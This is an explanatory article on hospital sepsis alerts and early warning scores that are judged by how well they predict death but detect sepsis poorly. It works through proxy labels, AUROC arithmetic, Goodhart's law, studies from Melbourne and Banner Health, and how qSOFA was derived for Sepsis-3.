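# Hospital risk scores that predict death but miss the condition they were built to find

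## What a hospital risk score predicts, and how it can miss its condition

A hospital risk score is a number that represents a patient's chance of a particular harm. Staff or software calculate it from routine measurements, and an alert goes to a nurse or doctor when it passes a set threshold. Some scores are meant to detect any kind of deterioration, and others a specific condition. The usual example is sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's dysregulated response to infection.

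An alert built to find sepsis can end up flagging patients who are very ill for any reason. Very ill patients die more often, so the alert looks accurate when researchers check it against deaths and much less accurate when they check it against sepsis. This can result from what the developers chose to count, even if they made no mistake in the calculation.

### From measurements to an alert

The most familiar scores are early warning scores, which doctors proposed after research in the late 20th century documented unnecessary deaths among hospital patients. In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) reviewed 95 articles on these scores and estimated that they are used hundreds of millions of times a year. NICE, the United Kingdom's national guidance body, makes them a standard of care.

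The simplest risk score is a sheet of points. Every few hours a nurse measures the patient's breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level. A normal reading scores zero, and other readings score more points the further they are from normal. The nurse then adds up the points. A middling total might require the nurse to repeat the readings within the hour, and a high total might require a call to a doctor. An electronic version calculates the total automatically in the patient's record. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that also use blood tests, drug orders, fluid balance and how each reading has changed over time.

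Hardly any of the measurements in early warning scores are specific to infection. Gerry and colleagues examined how 34 of these scores were developed, and found that 30 include breathing rate, 28 heart rate, and 24 each oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure. Pneumonia can cause fast breathing, but so can heart failure, a clot in the lung or a panic attack. Temperature comes closest to a sign of infection, but fevers have other causes and some patients with sepsis don't have one.

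Experts set the points by consensus for three of the 34 scores, and developers adapted an older score for two more and derived the other 29 from data. The usual method is to take the records of past patients, mark each one as having had the outcome or not, and use software to find the weights that best separate the two groups. Marking a different outcome would give the same readings different weights, and so produce a different score.

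### Condition, label, yardstick and action

The phrase "sepsis alert" combines four things that don't always match. The intended condition is what users want the score to find, in this case sepsis. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as a billing code, a set of laboratory criteria, or death. When the records don't reliably identify the intended condition, the label is called a proxy label. The third is the outcome researchers use to evaluate the finished score, which may differ from the label. The fourth is the action staff take when the alert fires.

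A risk score's target condition, training label, evaluation outcome and use can all differ. A hospital may want to find sepsis, buy a model trained on billing codes, judge it by deaths, and use it to send a senior nurse to the bedside. Death is an especially common outcome for evaluation. In the review by Gerry and colleagues, it was the main outcome in 10 of the 23 studies that built a score by prediction modelling (44%), and in 66 of the 84 that tested one on new patients (79%).

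Which errors matter depends on what the alert prompts staff to do. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) describes early warning scores as support for decisions about triage and early intervention. An alert that fires for any severe illness is useful for that purpose, because a patient who is bleeding internally needs a doctor as urgently as one with sepsis. But if the alert prompts staff to start antibiotics, the bleeding patient gets a drug that doesn't treat the bleeding and may lose an hour in which someone could have looked for it.

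In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write *Y\** for what decision-makers care about but cannot observe (here the condition), and *Y* for its proxy in the data (here the recorded label). Developers first decide how recorded information will stand in for *Y\**, which is the measurement step, and then train a model to predict that stand-in from the patient's readings, which is the prediction step. Testing the model on patients held back from training checks only the prediction step, because *Y\** is missing for those patients too. A developer who trains on deaths and reports high accuracy has therefore assumed, perhaps without saying so, that *Y\** and *Y* are the same.

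### Why sepsis is hard to label and death is easy

No single test confirms sepsis. Researchers who work from records mostly apply Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition, as suspected infection plus a rise of at least 2 points in SOFA, which scores how badly six organ systems are failing. Mou and colleagues write that "suspected infection" has no objective and uniform standard, and that SOFA depends on several laboratory tests and clinical judgements that hospitals make to differing degrees. They say this makes the sepsis label itself ambiguous and delayed.

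The record also shows a doctor's suspicion of infection only indirectly, usually through an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. If the doctor suspects infection late, the sepsis label comes late, and if nobody suspects it, the patient may be recorded as never having had sepsis. Organ failure is no clearer as evidence of sepsis, because heart failure and long-standing kidney disease also cause it.

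A study must also define time zero, the moment at which it counts sepsis as having begun. Early-identification models usually try to warn 4 to 24 hours ahead, according to Mou and colleagues, so moving time zero by a few hours can turn an early warning into a late one. Global estimates also vary widely, from about 49 million cases for 2017 to about 166 million for 2021 in the same review. The pandemic must account for some of that increase, but much of a rise this large in four years probably comes from how cases were counted.

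Death is easier to establish than sepsis. Every hospital records its date and usually its time, and no panel of experts has to decide whether it occurred. Preventing deaths is also much of the reason for wanting to catch sepsis early, so a score that predicts death can seem to predict the outcome that matters.

A death label, though, doesn't record the cause of death or the effect of treatment. People die in hospital of strokes, cancers and heart attacks, and the label doesn't distinguish between them. Guerdan and colleagues point out that in medicine, past decisions change the outcomes that later become labels. If doctors spot a patient's sepsis early and treat it well, and the patient goes home, the training data will count that patient as a negative case, which the model need not flag, even though a sepsis alert is meant to find such patients.

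Mou and colleagues list onset prediction (who is about to develop sepsis) and prognosis (which patients with sepsis will do badly) as separate tasks. A death label on a general ward matches neither task, because it marks patients who die of any cause.

### Four measures, and 10,000 patients

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the score flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the score does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. All three depend on a reference standard, the method a study uses to decide who had the condition, so they can change when the standard changes.

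Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold for an alert. Lowering the threshold flags more patients with sepsis, but also more patients without it. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. *ROC Analysis for Paired Comparison Data* (2022) describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

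An alert that only answers yes or no has a single threshold, which makes its AUROC easy to work out by hand. Draw one patient with the outcome and one without. The alert ranks the pair correctly if it flags only the patient with the outcome, and if it treats both alike the tie counts as half. Writing *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

AUROC = *Se* × *Sp* + ½ [*Se* (1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*) *Sp*] = (*Se* + *Sp*) / 2

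The AUROC of a yes/no alert is the mean of its sensitivity and specificity. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the standard practice of joining the observed points of the curve with straight lines. For a yes/no alert, this gives two lines that meet at one corner, and the area under them equals that mean.

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 inpatients, 400 of whom have sepsis. Severity means how ill a patient is, whatever the cause. Of the patients with sepsis, 200 are severely ill, as are 480 of the 9,600 without it. The risk of death depends only on severity, and is 20% for severely ill patients and 0.5% for everyone else. The hospital installs an alert that flags every severely ill patient and nobody else.

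| | Flagged (severely ill) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| No sepsis | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| All patients | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 136 | 47 | 183 |

The alert finds 200 of the 400 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 50%. Of the 680 it flags, 200 have sepsis, a PPV of 29%. The same alert judged against each outcome in turn looks like this:

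| Judged against | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 50% | 95% | 29% | 0.73 |
| Death | 74% | 94% | 20% | 0.84 |

This alert uses no information about infection. It reaches 0.73 for sepsis only because half of the patients with sepsis are severely ill, compared with 5% of the others. It reaches 0.84 for death because severe illness causes the deaths in this example. A hospital that saw only the figure for death would think the alert was rather good, but it would still miss half of the patients with sepsis. Those 200 patients are not yet severely ill, and are presumably the ones early treatment could help most.

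The PPV is higher for sepsis (29%) than for death (20%) only because the example has more than twice as many patients with sepsis as deaths. Someone who compared only PPVs would therefore conclude that the alert does better at sepsis, even though its AUROC is higher for death.

The example is kinder to the argument than a real ward would be. Sepsis surely adds some risk of death beyond what a severity measure captures, and real alerts usually include a few readings that lean towards infection, so real gaps may be narrower. (The section on testing adds a second alert to the same 10,000 patients.)

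Some statisticians would reject the AUROC entirely. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that no use of the ROC curve coherently informs a clinical decision. A doctor deciding on treatment needs the probability that this patient is ill given the prediction, and PPV gives that probability for a flagged patient. The ROC curve instead gives the probability of a flag given that the patient is ill. This argument seems right for a doctor who has just received the alert. It is weaker for someone choosing between two scores, because PPV depends on how common the condition is. If the severity alert were used on a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis instead of 4%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would drop from 29% to about 9%. Neither measure helps if it is calculated against the wrong outcome.

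### Goodhart's law

Relying on a stand-in measure can make it less reliable, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to show that the amount of money people held was fairly stably related to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding to argue for lifting its direct controls on credit, but within a couple of years the relation no longer held. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that such relations were becoming unreliable in most developed countries, and that the worst failure nearly always involved the central bank's preferred indicator. He bases a general rule on this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, which says that once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. The best-known version, "When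 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Why should it collapse? Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The *regressional* variant comes from noise. If the proxy is the goal plus random error, picking the cases with the highest proxy values also picks cases with large errors. The patients with the ten highest scores on a ward will be, on average, a little less ill than their scores suggest, because some of them are there partly due to a loose oxygen probe or a miscounted breathing rate. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since one can use Bayes' theorem to discount high readings. These claims are compatible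 because discounting corrects the expectation but cannot restore the information lost to noise.

In the *extremal* variant, the patients selected have scores so high that the usual relation between score and condition no longer holds. A moderately fast pulse may well accompany infection, but a pulse of 190 beats a minute is more likely to come from a heart rhythm disorder. The patients ranked highest by a pulse-based sepsis score may therefore not have sepsis.

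The *causal* variant occurs only when someone intervenes. Two quantities can move together without either controlling the other, and acting on one then breaks the link. For example, paracetamol lowers a feverish patient's temperature, which lowers the risk score too, but the infection continues.

*Adversarial* failures involve other people with their own aims. English emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the Independent Social Research Foundation, reports Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until managers were sure of meeting the target, and relabelled hallway trolleys as beds.

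### Proxies that start out poor and proxies that wear out

The severity alert in the example missed half the sepsis cases on its first day because it used death as a proxy for sepsis, and death has many other causes. Manheim and Garrabrant list this structure under "ignored additional cause". They reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimisation causes the relation between proxy and goal to collapse, so it does not apply here, since nobody gamed the alert or pushed it to extremes. Guerdan and colleagues would call the flaw outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between the target and the label that stands for it.

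A proxy can also start out fairly accurate and get worse once it is used to rank performance. Suppose recorded sepsis deaths track real ones quite well, and the hospital then begins to rank its wards by them. Some doctors start to write "pneumonia" where they used to write "sepsis", so the records become a worse proxy. A study that used only the years before the ranking would not detect this problem.

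Training a model can also do this to a proxy, because training is a form of optimisation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest case, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, pushing the measure ever higher does very little harm. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then a higher measure among the top scorers goes with a lower value of the goal, so further optimisation makes things worse.

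A poor choice of proxy and hard optimisation can also combine, as the example of the 10,000 patients shows. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. A perfect model for death would flag the 183 patients who are going to die, but only 41 of them have sepsis (40 of the severely ill and 1 of the rest). The AUROC for death rises from 0.84 to 1, while sensitivity for sepsis falls from 50% to about 10%. Part of that fall comes from flagging fewer patients, but PPV for sepsis also falls, from 29% to 22%. On these numbers, a developer who kept improving the death prediction would end up with a worse sepsis alert than the crude one.

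A hospital can detect a poor proxy before installing the alert by comparing the alert's results with actual sepsis cases in old records. It can then fix the problem by using a better label. A proxy that tracks sepsis well at first but less well later will pass that comparison, so the hospital has to repeat it after staff have begun responding to live alerts.

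## A Melbourne sepsis alert that flagged high-risk patients but missed most sepsis

*Rule-Based Electronic Sepsis Alerts Identify High-Risk Patients Despite Poor Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Lowney, Hirth and colleagues, compares two years of live sepsis alerts at a hospital run by Eastern Health, a public health service in Melbourne, with the sepsis cases in the hospital's own records. The paper is a preprint, and no journal appears to have published it yet. Its evidence for poor diagnostic accuracy is fairly strong. The alert identified high-risk patients in the sense that flagged patients died far more often than others, but most of the patients who died never triggered it.

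### How the alert worked

The hospital introduced an electronic record system in October 2017. It came with a sepsis alert that continuously checked vital signs and blood results against fixed limits. There were six minor criteria:

- fewer than 11 or more than 24 breaths a minute
- a pulse below 51 or above 119
- a temperature below 35.5°C or above 38.5°C
- a white cell count below 4 or above 12 billion per litre
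- a high level of immature white cells
- a change in behaviour

The major criteria were signs of organ dysfunction, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, a lactate above 2 mmol/L or a sharp rise in creatinine, which suggests the kidneys are failing.

Three minor criteria within a set time triggered a "possible sepsis alert", which went to the bedside nurse. Two minor criteria plus at least one major criterion triggered a "sepsis alert", which also went to the treating doctor. The record system then offered the nurse guidance on starting tests and treatment for suspected sepsis and gave the doctors a treatment pathway.

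Lowney and colleagues write that the rules follow Sepsis-3, but Sepsis-3 requires suspected infection and neither alert did. A high temperature or white cell count can point towards infection, but a patient could trigger both alerts without either. Someone bleeding internally, with a pulse of 125, 26 breaths a minute and a systolic pressure of 85, would meet two minor criteria and one major one, and the nurse would be prompted to treat sepsis. The possible sepsis alert didn't require organ dysfunction either, so it could fire for a patient who had neither infection nor organ dysfunction.

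### Who had sepsis, and whom the alert flagged

The study covers adult inpatient admissions in 2018 and 2019. Lowney and colleagues used the hospital's administrative diagnosis codes to decide which patients had sepsis. An admission counted as sepsis if it had at least one code for an acute infection and another for acute organ dysfunction in the same period. A code for sepsis itself was not enough, because such codes are a poor guide to who has it. Earlier work had validated this method against doctors' reviews of patient charts.

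The paper's abstract gives the number of records as 149,053, but the text and tables give 142,053, and only the lower number matches the counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 1,331 | 3,727 | 5,058 |
| No sepsis | 2,680 | 134,315 | 136,995 |
| All admissions | 4,011 | 138,042 | 142,053 |

The alert flagged 1,331 of the 5,058 admissions with sepsis, a sensitivity of 26.3%. Its PPV was 33.2%, so about two in three flagged patients did not have sepsis by this standard. Specificity was 98%. The AUROC, which for a yes/no alert is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.62. Before the analysis, Lowney and colleagues had set 0.7 as acceptable and 0.8 as desirable.

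Some of the false alerts were for patients who had infections. Of the 4,011 flagged patients, 2,356 had a code for infection, and 1,331 of these also had the organ dysfunction code needed to count as sepsis cases. By subtraction, 1,025 flagged patients had an infection without coded organ dysfunction, and 1,655 (41% of those flagged) had no coded infection.

### Could the records be wrong?

Codes depend on what doctors write down, and coders can miss a diagnosis or record one that wasn't there. A pair of codes also doesn't show that the infection caused the organ dysfunction. A patient with a urine infection whose kidneys failed because of dehydration could count as a sepsis case.

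Coding errors would have to be very common to raise the alert's sensitivity to even 50%, though. If all 2,680 patients with false alerts really had sepsis and the coders had missed every one of them, sensitivity would rise only to 52%, assuming the 3,727 unflagged cases were still genuine. If the coders had instead recorded sepsis in patients who never had it, about 2,400 of the 3,727 unflagged cases would have to be mistakes for sensitivity to reach 50%, with no such mistakes among the flagged cases.

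The study's figure of 26.3% is best read as the alert's sensitivity on the wards, because Lowney and colleagues left out alerts that fired in the emergency department. They did this because many conditions can mimic sepsis while staff are assessing and resuscitating a patient there. But they kept patients who were later admitted from the emergency department, so someone who arrived with pneumonia and sepsis, triggered the alert there and improved on the ward would count as a missed case. For the whole system to reach a sensitivity of 50%, emergency alerts would have had to catch about 1,200 of the 3,727 missed cases, or roughly a third, which is quite possible.

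Other features of the study probably make the alert look more accurate than it was. The study counted alerts at any time during the inpatient stay, and the codes cover the whole stay, so an alert triggered by bleeding on day nine would count as correct if the patient had sepsis on day two. Staff also saw the alerts, so a doctor who received one may have been more likely to look for sepsis and record it, which would raise the PPV.

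The hospital turned the alert off in response to these results and as the COVID-19 pandemic approached. Lowney and colleagues argue that keeping an alert with low sensitivity might have led to missed cases and delayed treatment. This is true only if staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe. Otherwise, staff would miss fewer cases with an alert that detects a quarter of them than with no alert. The false alerts are a more direct reason to withdraw it, since each one prompted staff to consider sepsis treatment. The preprint cites a 2019 study of a similar alert at five hospitals, *Does use of electronic alerts for systemic inflammatory response*, as evidence that such alerts can lead to misdiagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics.

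### Did the alert find patients at risk of dying?

Of the flagged patients, 6% died in hospital and 13% were admitted to intensive care, compared with 0.8% and 2% of the others. Lowney and colleagues conclude that the alert identified patients at risk of deterioration, and suggest that an expanded version might be useful for that purpose.

They used a different standard of evidence for this conclusion than for sepsis. They asked how many sepsis cases the alert caught and how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, but for death they asked only whether it was more common among flagged patients. The table below shows both kinds of evidence for all three outcomes. The preprint gives the percentages for flagged and unflagged patients, or the counts behind them. The ratios, and the sensitivity and AUROC for death and intensive care, are calculated from those figures.

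| Outcome | Rate if flagged | Rate if not flagged | Ratio | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 33.2% | 2.7% | 12.3 | 26% | 0.62 |
| Death in hospital | 6% | 0.8% | 7.5 | 18% | 0.58 |
| Intensive care | 13% | 2% | 6.5 | 16% | 0.57 |

The published percentages imply about 240 deaths among flagged patients and about 1,100 among the rest, so the alert flagged only about 18% of the patients who died. Because the percentages are rounded, the true figure could be from 16% to 20%. The alert did worse for death than for sepsis by either measure. Lowney and colleagues write that an AUROC of 0.62 makes it an inefficient test for sepsis, and by that standard it is also an inefficient test for death, where its AUROC was 0.58.

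This differs from the severity-only alert in the example of 10,000 patients, which was much better at identifying patients who died than patients with sepsis. One likely reason is that the Melbourne reference standard requires organ dysfunction, which the alert measured directly, while patients can die in hospital without having three abnormal readings in the same window. For example, a patient receiving palliative care may have few blood tests and no routine vital signs in the last days of life.

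### Why a high relative risk can go with poor detection

The ratio of two groups' death rates is the relative risk. It describes the average patient in each group, but it doesn't show how many deaths fall in each group, which also depends on the groups' sizes. If an alert flags a share *p* of all patients, and the relative risk is *R*, then:

Sensitivity = *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*)

The Melbourne alert flagged 2.8% of admissions, so *p* is 0.028. With *R* at 7.5, the formula gives a sensitivity of 18%. The unflagged patients had a much lower risk of death, but there were 34 times as many of them, so most deaths were in that group. To catch 80% of deaths while flagging only 2.8% of admissions, the alert would have needed a relative risk of about 138.

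Lowney and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both death and intensive care, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. But with 142,053 admissions, even a difference too small to matter to a doctor could produce a p-value that low.

The authors' reading still has some merit. A senior nurse with time to see six extra patients a day might reasonably start with a group in which 6% will die and 13% will go to intensive care. The alert can help with that choice even if it misses many other high-risk patients. But a hospital that wants a safety net for deteriorating patients needs an alert that catches most of them, and this one did not.

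### Who was in the comparison group

The relative risk also depends heavily on who the unflagged patients were. According to the preprint, the cohort consists of multiday admissions, and the hospital has 25,000 of these a year. That would make about 50,000 in two years, but the study has 142,053, with a mean stay of 1.9 days. The cohort probably includes many people who came in for a short planned procedure and went home the same day.

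Such patients hardly ever die, get sepsis or trigger an alert, so including them lowers the death rate in the unflagged group and raises the flagged group's relative risk. Suppose about 92,000 of the admissions were of this kind and none involved an alert, sepsis or a death. Without them, the death rate among unflagged patients would be 2.4% instead of 0.8%. The relative risk of death would fall from 7.5 to 2.5, and that of sepsis from 12.3 to about 4. Sensitivity would not change for either outcome, since the excluded patients had neither.

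Flagged patients stayed for 7.4 days on average, and the others for 1.8 days. Part of this difference must arise because longer stays make an alert more likely. A patient who stays for two weeks has many more readings taken than one who stays overnight, and so has many more chances to cross the limits. The median time to the first alert was 2 days, by which point many of the unflagged patients had probably gone home. Patients who stay longer are also sicker on average, which would strengthen the link between alerts and deaths.

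Flagged patients differed in other ways that staff could see without an alert. Emergency admissions made up 87% of the flagged group and 43% of the rest. At least one long-term illness on a standard list was present in 73% of flagged patients, compared with 48% of the others. Transfers from other hospitals made up 31% of flagged patients but only 2% of the others. Hospitals often transfer patients because they need more intensive treatment, so the receiving doctors already know they are ill. Lowney and colleagues don't adjust the death rates for any of these differences.

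Transfers affect the sepsis results too. Among transferred patients, the alert had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a PPV of 44.5%, far better than in the hospital as a whole. These percentages imply that transfers accounted for about 555 of the 1,331 correct alerts, or 42%, though they were only 3% of admissions. Among patients the hospital admitted itself, the alert caught about 780 of some 4,450 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of about 17%. Lowney and colleagues don't explain this gap, but transferred patients may have been further into their illness when they arrived, with more readings outside the limits.

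### A similar alert reported as a predictor of death

Banner Health, an American hospital group, built its alert from much the same criteria but reported far better results, because it judged the alert by how well it predicted deaths. In *Real-Time Automated Sampling of Electronic Medical Records Predicts Hospital Mortality*, Khurana, Groves and colleagues (2016) applied the alert to 312,214 patients in 24 hospitals. It fired when a patient had at least two of the four signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) and at least one of 14 signs of organ dysfunction. SIRS is an older set of criteria for inflammation, based on pulse, breathing, temperature and white cell count. Like the Melbourne rules, the Banner alert requires no evidence of infection.

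In the first half of the study the alert flagged 18.8% of patients. Of these, 5.2% died, compared with 0.2% of the others. In the second half, which tested the alert on new patients, it had a sensitivity of 0.86 for death, a specificity of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.84. Khurana and colleagues call these "excellent test characteristics".

Flagged patients were about as likely to die at Banner (5.2%) as in Melbourne (6%). But Banner's alert flagged nearly seven times as large a share of patients, and the patients it left unflagged had a very low death rate. Putting a relative risk of 26 and a flagged share of 18.8% into the formula gives the published sensitivity of 86%. The SIRS limits are much easier to cross: a pulse above 90 counts as abnormal, while the Melbourne alert required a pulse above 119. Banner also counted alerts in the emergency department, which made up around 30% of the total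 according to a trade summary from HealthManagement.org, *Study: EMR Alerts Used to Identify At-Risk Patients*.

Banner's alert therefore combined good detection with a high relative risk, but it flagged almost one patient in five. The unadjusted odds of death were 30 times higher among flagged patients than among the others. After Khurana and colleagues adjusted for other differences between patients, flagged patients had 4 times the hazard of death. Hazards and odds are different measures, so the two figures can't be compared exactly, but the drop suggests that those other differences explained much of the extra risk. The Melbourne death rates have not been adjusted in this way.

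The abstract by Khurana and colleagues reports deaths, days in hospital and days on a ventilator, but not how many of the flagged patients had sepsis. The best available evidence on that comes from a much smaller study at one of Banner's hospitals in Phoenix, which Khurana and Groves co-wrote. Raschke, Owen-Reece and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical Performance Of An Automated Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS)*, checked 40 patients within six hours of an alert. A doctor went to the bedside, interviewed the nurse and read the chart, then checked the chart again 48 hours later for infection test results.

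Only four of the 40 had severe sepsis, a positive predictive value of 10% (95% confidence interval 4% to 23%). Seven others had a different life-threatening illness, such as a clot in the lung, pancreatitis or heart failure. Another seven had a less serious problem, and 22 had no new illness that could explain the alert. The causes of these false alerts included a faulty oxygen monitor, a patient sitting up after surgery and a family argument.

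If the 10% rate also held for the 29,317 patients flagged in the first half of the larger study, about 2,900 of them had severe sepsis, with a confidence interval of about 1,200 to 6,700. This estimate is rough because the 40 patients came from one hospital, more than half were in intensive care, and the researchers did not choose them at random.

Banner had used the alert since 2010 to warn clinicians of possible severe sepsis. After the bedside study, Raschke and colleagues decided to redirect later versions towards detecting any acute deterioration. This was reasonable given the results, but their data give only modest support for the new purpose. The PPV for life-threatening illness was 28%. Even an alert that predicts death well can give staff little new information. In nine of the 11 life-threatening cases, staff had clearly recognised the illness before the alert fired, and in the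 other two the alert came at about the time treatment began.

### Whether the answer is machine learning

Lowney and colleagues conclude that their results show the limits of fixed rules and the need for machine learning, which can combine many measurements and track changes over time. They cite studies in which such models outperformed rules, but acknowledge that further research is needed to show whether the models do better in practice. Their own data can't settle this because they tested one set of rules and no machine-learning model. The results may simply reflect rules that had strict thresholds and did not require any sign of infection.

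Banner's later work gives some support to this explanation. Fountain, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Design of an Electronic Medical Record (EMR)-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, dropped the SIRS requirement and looked for signs of infection to pair with organ dysfunction. They reviewed the charts of 160 patients and kept the signs that were right more than half the time: a high white cell count, a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, and a new order for broad-spectrum antibiotics. Any one of these plus organ dysfunction had a PPV of 70% for severe sepsis. The same rule identified 53 of 60 patients in a separate group with severe sepsis, a sensitivity of 88%.

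The Melbourne alert also used temperature and white cell count, but these were two of its six criteria, so a patient could trigger it without either. The new Banner rule required at least one sign that pointed to infection.

The results come from a small pilot study and probably overstate how well the rule would work on a ward. The researchers picked equal numbers of patients for each type of sign instead of taking them as they came, which affects the PPV. Including the antibiotic order in the rule is also a problem, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection. Without it, sensitivity fell to 75%. In 28 of the 53 cases, the patient met the rule only after severe sepsis had begun, though within 90 minutes. Still, the pilot is evidence against blaming Melbourne's results on fixed rules in general.

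A machine learning model might well find better limits than the Melbourne designers did, and could use trends that a simple rule ignores. But it would need labels to learn from, and if the hospital used the same paired diagnosis codes, the model would learn to reproduce any errors in them.

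## Bedside scores chosen because they predict death: qSOFA and NEWS2

Sepsis-3, the definition that the Melbourne alert's rules were meant to follow, also relied heavily on data about deaths. No test could show which patients really had sepsis, so the specialists defining it compared possible criteria by how well each predicted death in hospital. One result was qSOFA, a three-item score that staff can work out at the bedside without a blood test. British hospitals mostly use NEWS2, which began as a general warning of deterioration.

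### How the Sepsis-3 group chose its criteria

In January 2014 the Society of Critical Care Medicine and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine convened a task force of 19 specialists to revise the definition of sepsis. Under the existing definition, which dated from 1991, sepsis meant an infection plus at least two of the four SIRS criteria:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a pulse above 90
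- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
- a white cell count above 12 or below 4 billion per litre, or more than 10% immature cells

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the task force unanimously considered the SIRS criteria unhelpful for identifying sepsis. Many hospital patients meet the criteria without ever having an infection. Yet one in eight intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand who had an infection and new organ failure did not meet them. The task force therefore based the new definition on organ dysfunction instead of inflammation. It recognised that no clinical measure captures a "dysregulated response" to infection, so it needed a stand-in that doctors could measure.

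In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) searched 1.3 million patient records from 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania for cases of suspected infection. They kept the 148,907 records in which doctors had both taken a culture and given antibiotics within a set period, and about 4% of these patients died. The researchers used half of these records to build a new score and the other half to compare it with existing ones.

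They built the score on the assumption that death would be far more common in infected patients with sepsis than in those without it. For each measurement, they chose the cutoff that best separated patients who died from patients who survived. They then used regression to find a small set of measurements that together predicted death well. Three remained, each worth one point:

- a score of 13 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a 15-point measure of consciousness
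- a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less
- 22 or more breaths a minute

A score of two or more is positive. The task force later accepted any altered mental state for the first item because this made no significant difference to the predictions.

The main comparison looked at deaths in hospital. A second one, which gave similar results, counted patients who either died or spent at least three days in intensive care. These are the AUROCs for death in the half of the records that Seymour and colleagues kept for testing:

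| | Intensive care (7,932 patients, 16% died) | Elsewhere (66,522 patients, 3% died) |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and long-term illness only | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| With SIRS | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| With qSOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| With SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The AUROC of 0.81 that later papers often cite is for qSOFA combined with the patient's age, sex, race and long-term illnesses. Those background factors alone reach 0.69. Outside intensive care, qSOFA on its own flagged 70% of the patients who died and 22% of those who survived. As a yes/no test it therefore has an AUROC of 0.74, compared with about 0.68 for two or more SOFA points and 0.65 for two or more SIRS criteria. In four other sets of records, covering 706,399 patients at 165 hospitals, the AUROC for qSOFA with the background factors ranged from 0.71 to 0.78.

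The task force chose a rise of at least 2 SOFA points as its criterion for sepsis and recommended qSOFA as a quick check outside intensive care. A more complex organ-failure score predicted death slightly better than SOFA outside intensive care, but the task force preferred SOFA because it was simpler and better known. The SOFA criterion has since become a common label for training sepsis models.

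### What predictive validity assumes

In this approach, called predictive validity, researchers judge a measure by how well it predicts an outcome that the condition should make more likely. Seymour and colleagues chose death and long intensive care stays because these are objective, easy to count in any hospital, and more common in sepsis than in uncomplicated infection.

There is a good mathematical argument for the approach, provided one assumption holds. Take a group of patients with suspected infection. Let *a* be the share of those who die who had sepsis, and *b* the share of survivors who had it. Now assume that a yes/no criterion says nothing about a patient's risk of death beyond whether the patient has sepsis. With *Se* and *Sp* as its sensitivity and specificity for sepsis, it will flag *a Se* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *Sp*) of the patients who die and *b Se* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *Sp*) of the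 survivors. The difference between these is (*a* − *b*)(*Se* + *Sp* − 1), so:

AUROC for death − ½ = (*a* − *b*) × (AUROC for sepsis − ½)

Because the factor (*a* − *b*) is the same for every criterion, the criterion that predicts death best must also detect sepsis best, even if nobody knows which patients have sepsis.

The assumption fails if a criterion also measures how ill a patient is. One way to check is to look only at patients with sepsis. If the assumption held, the criterion would not predict death among them, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

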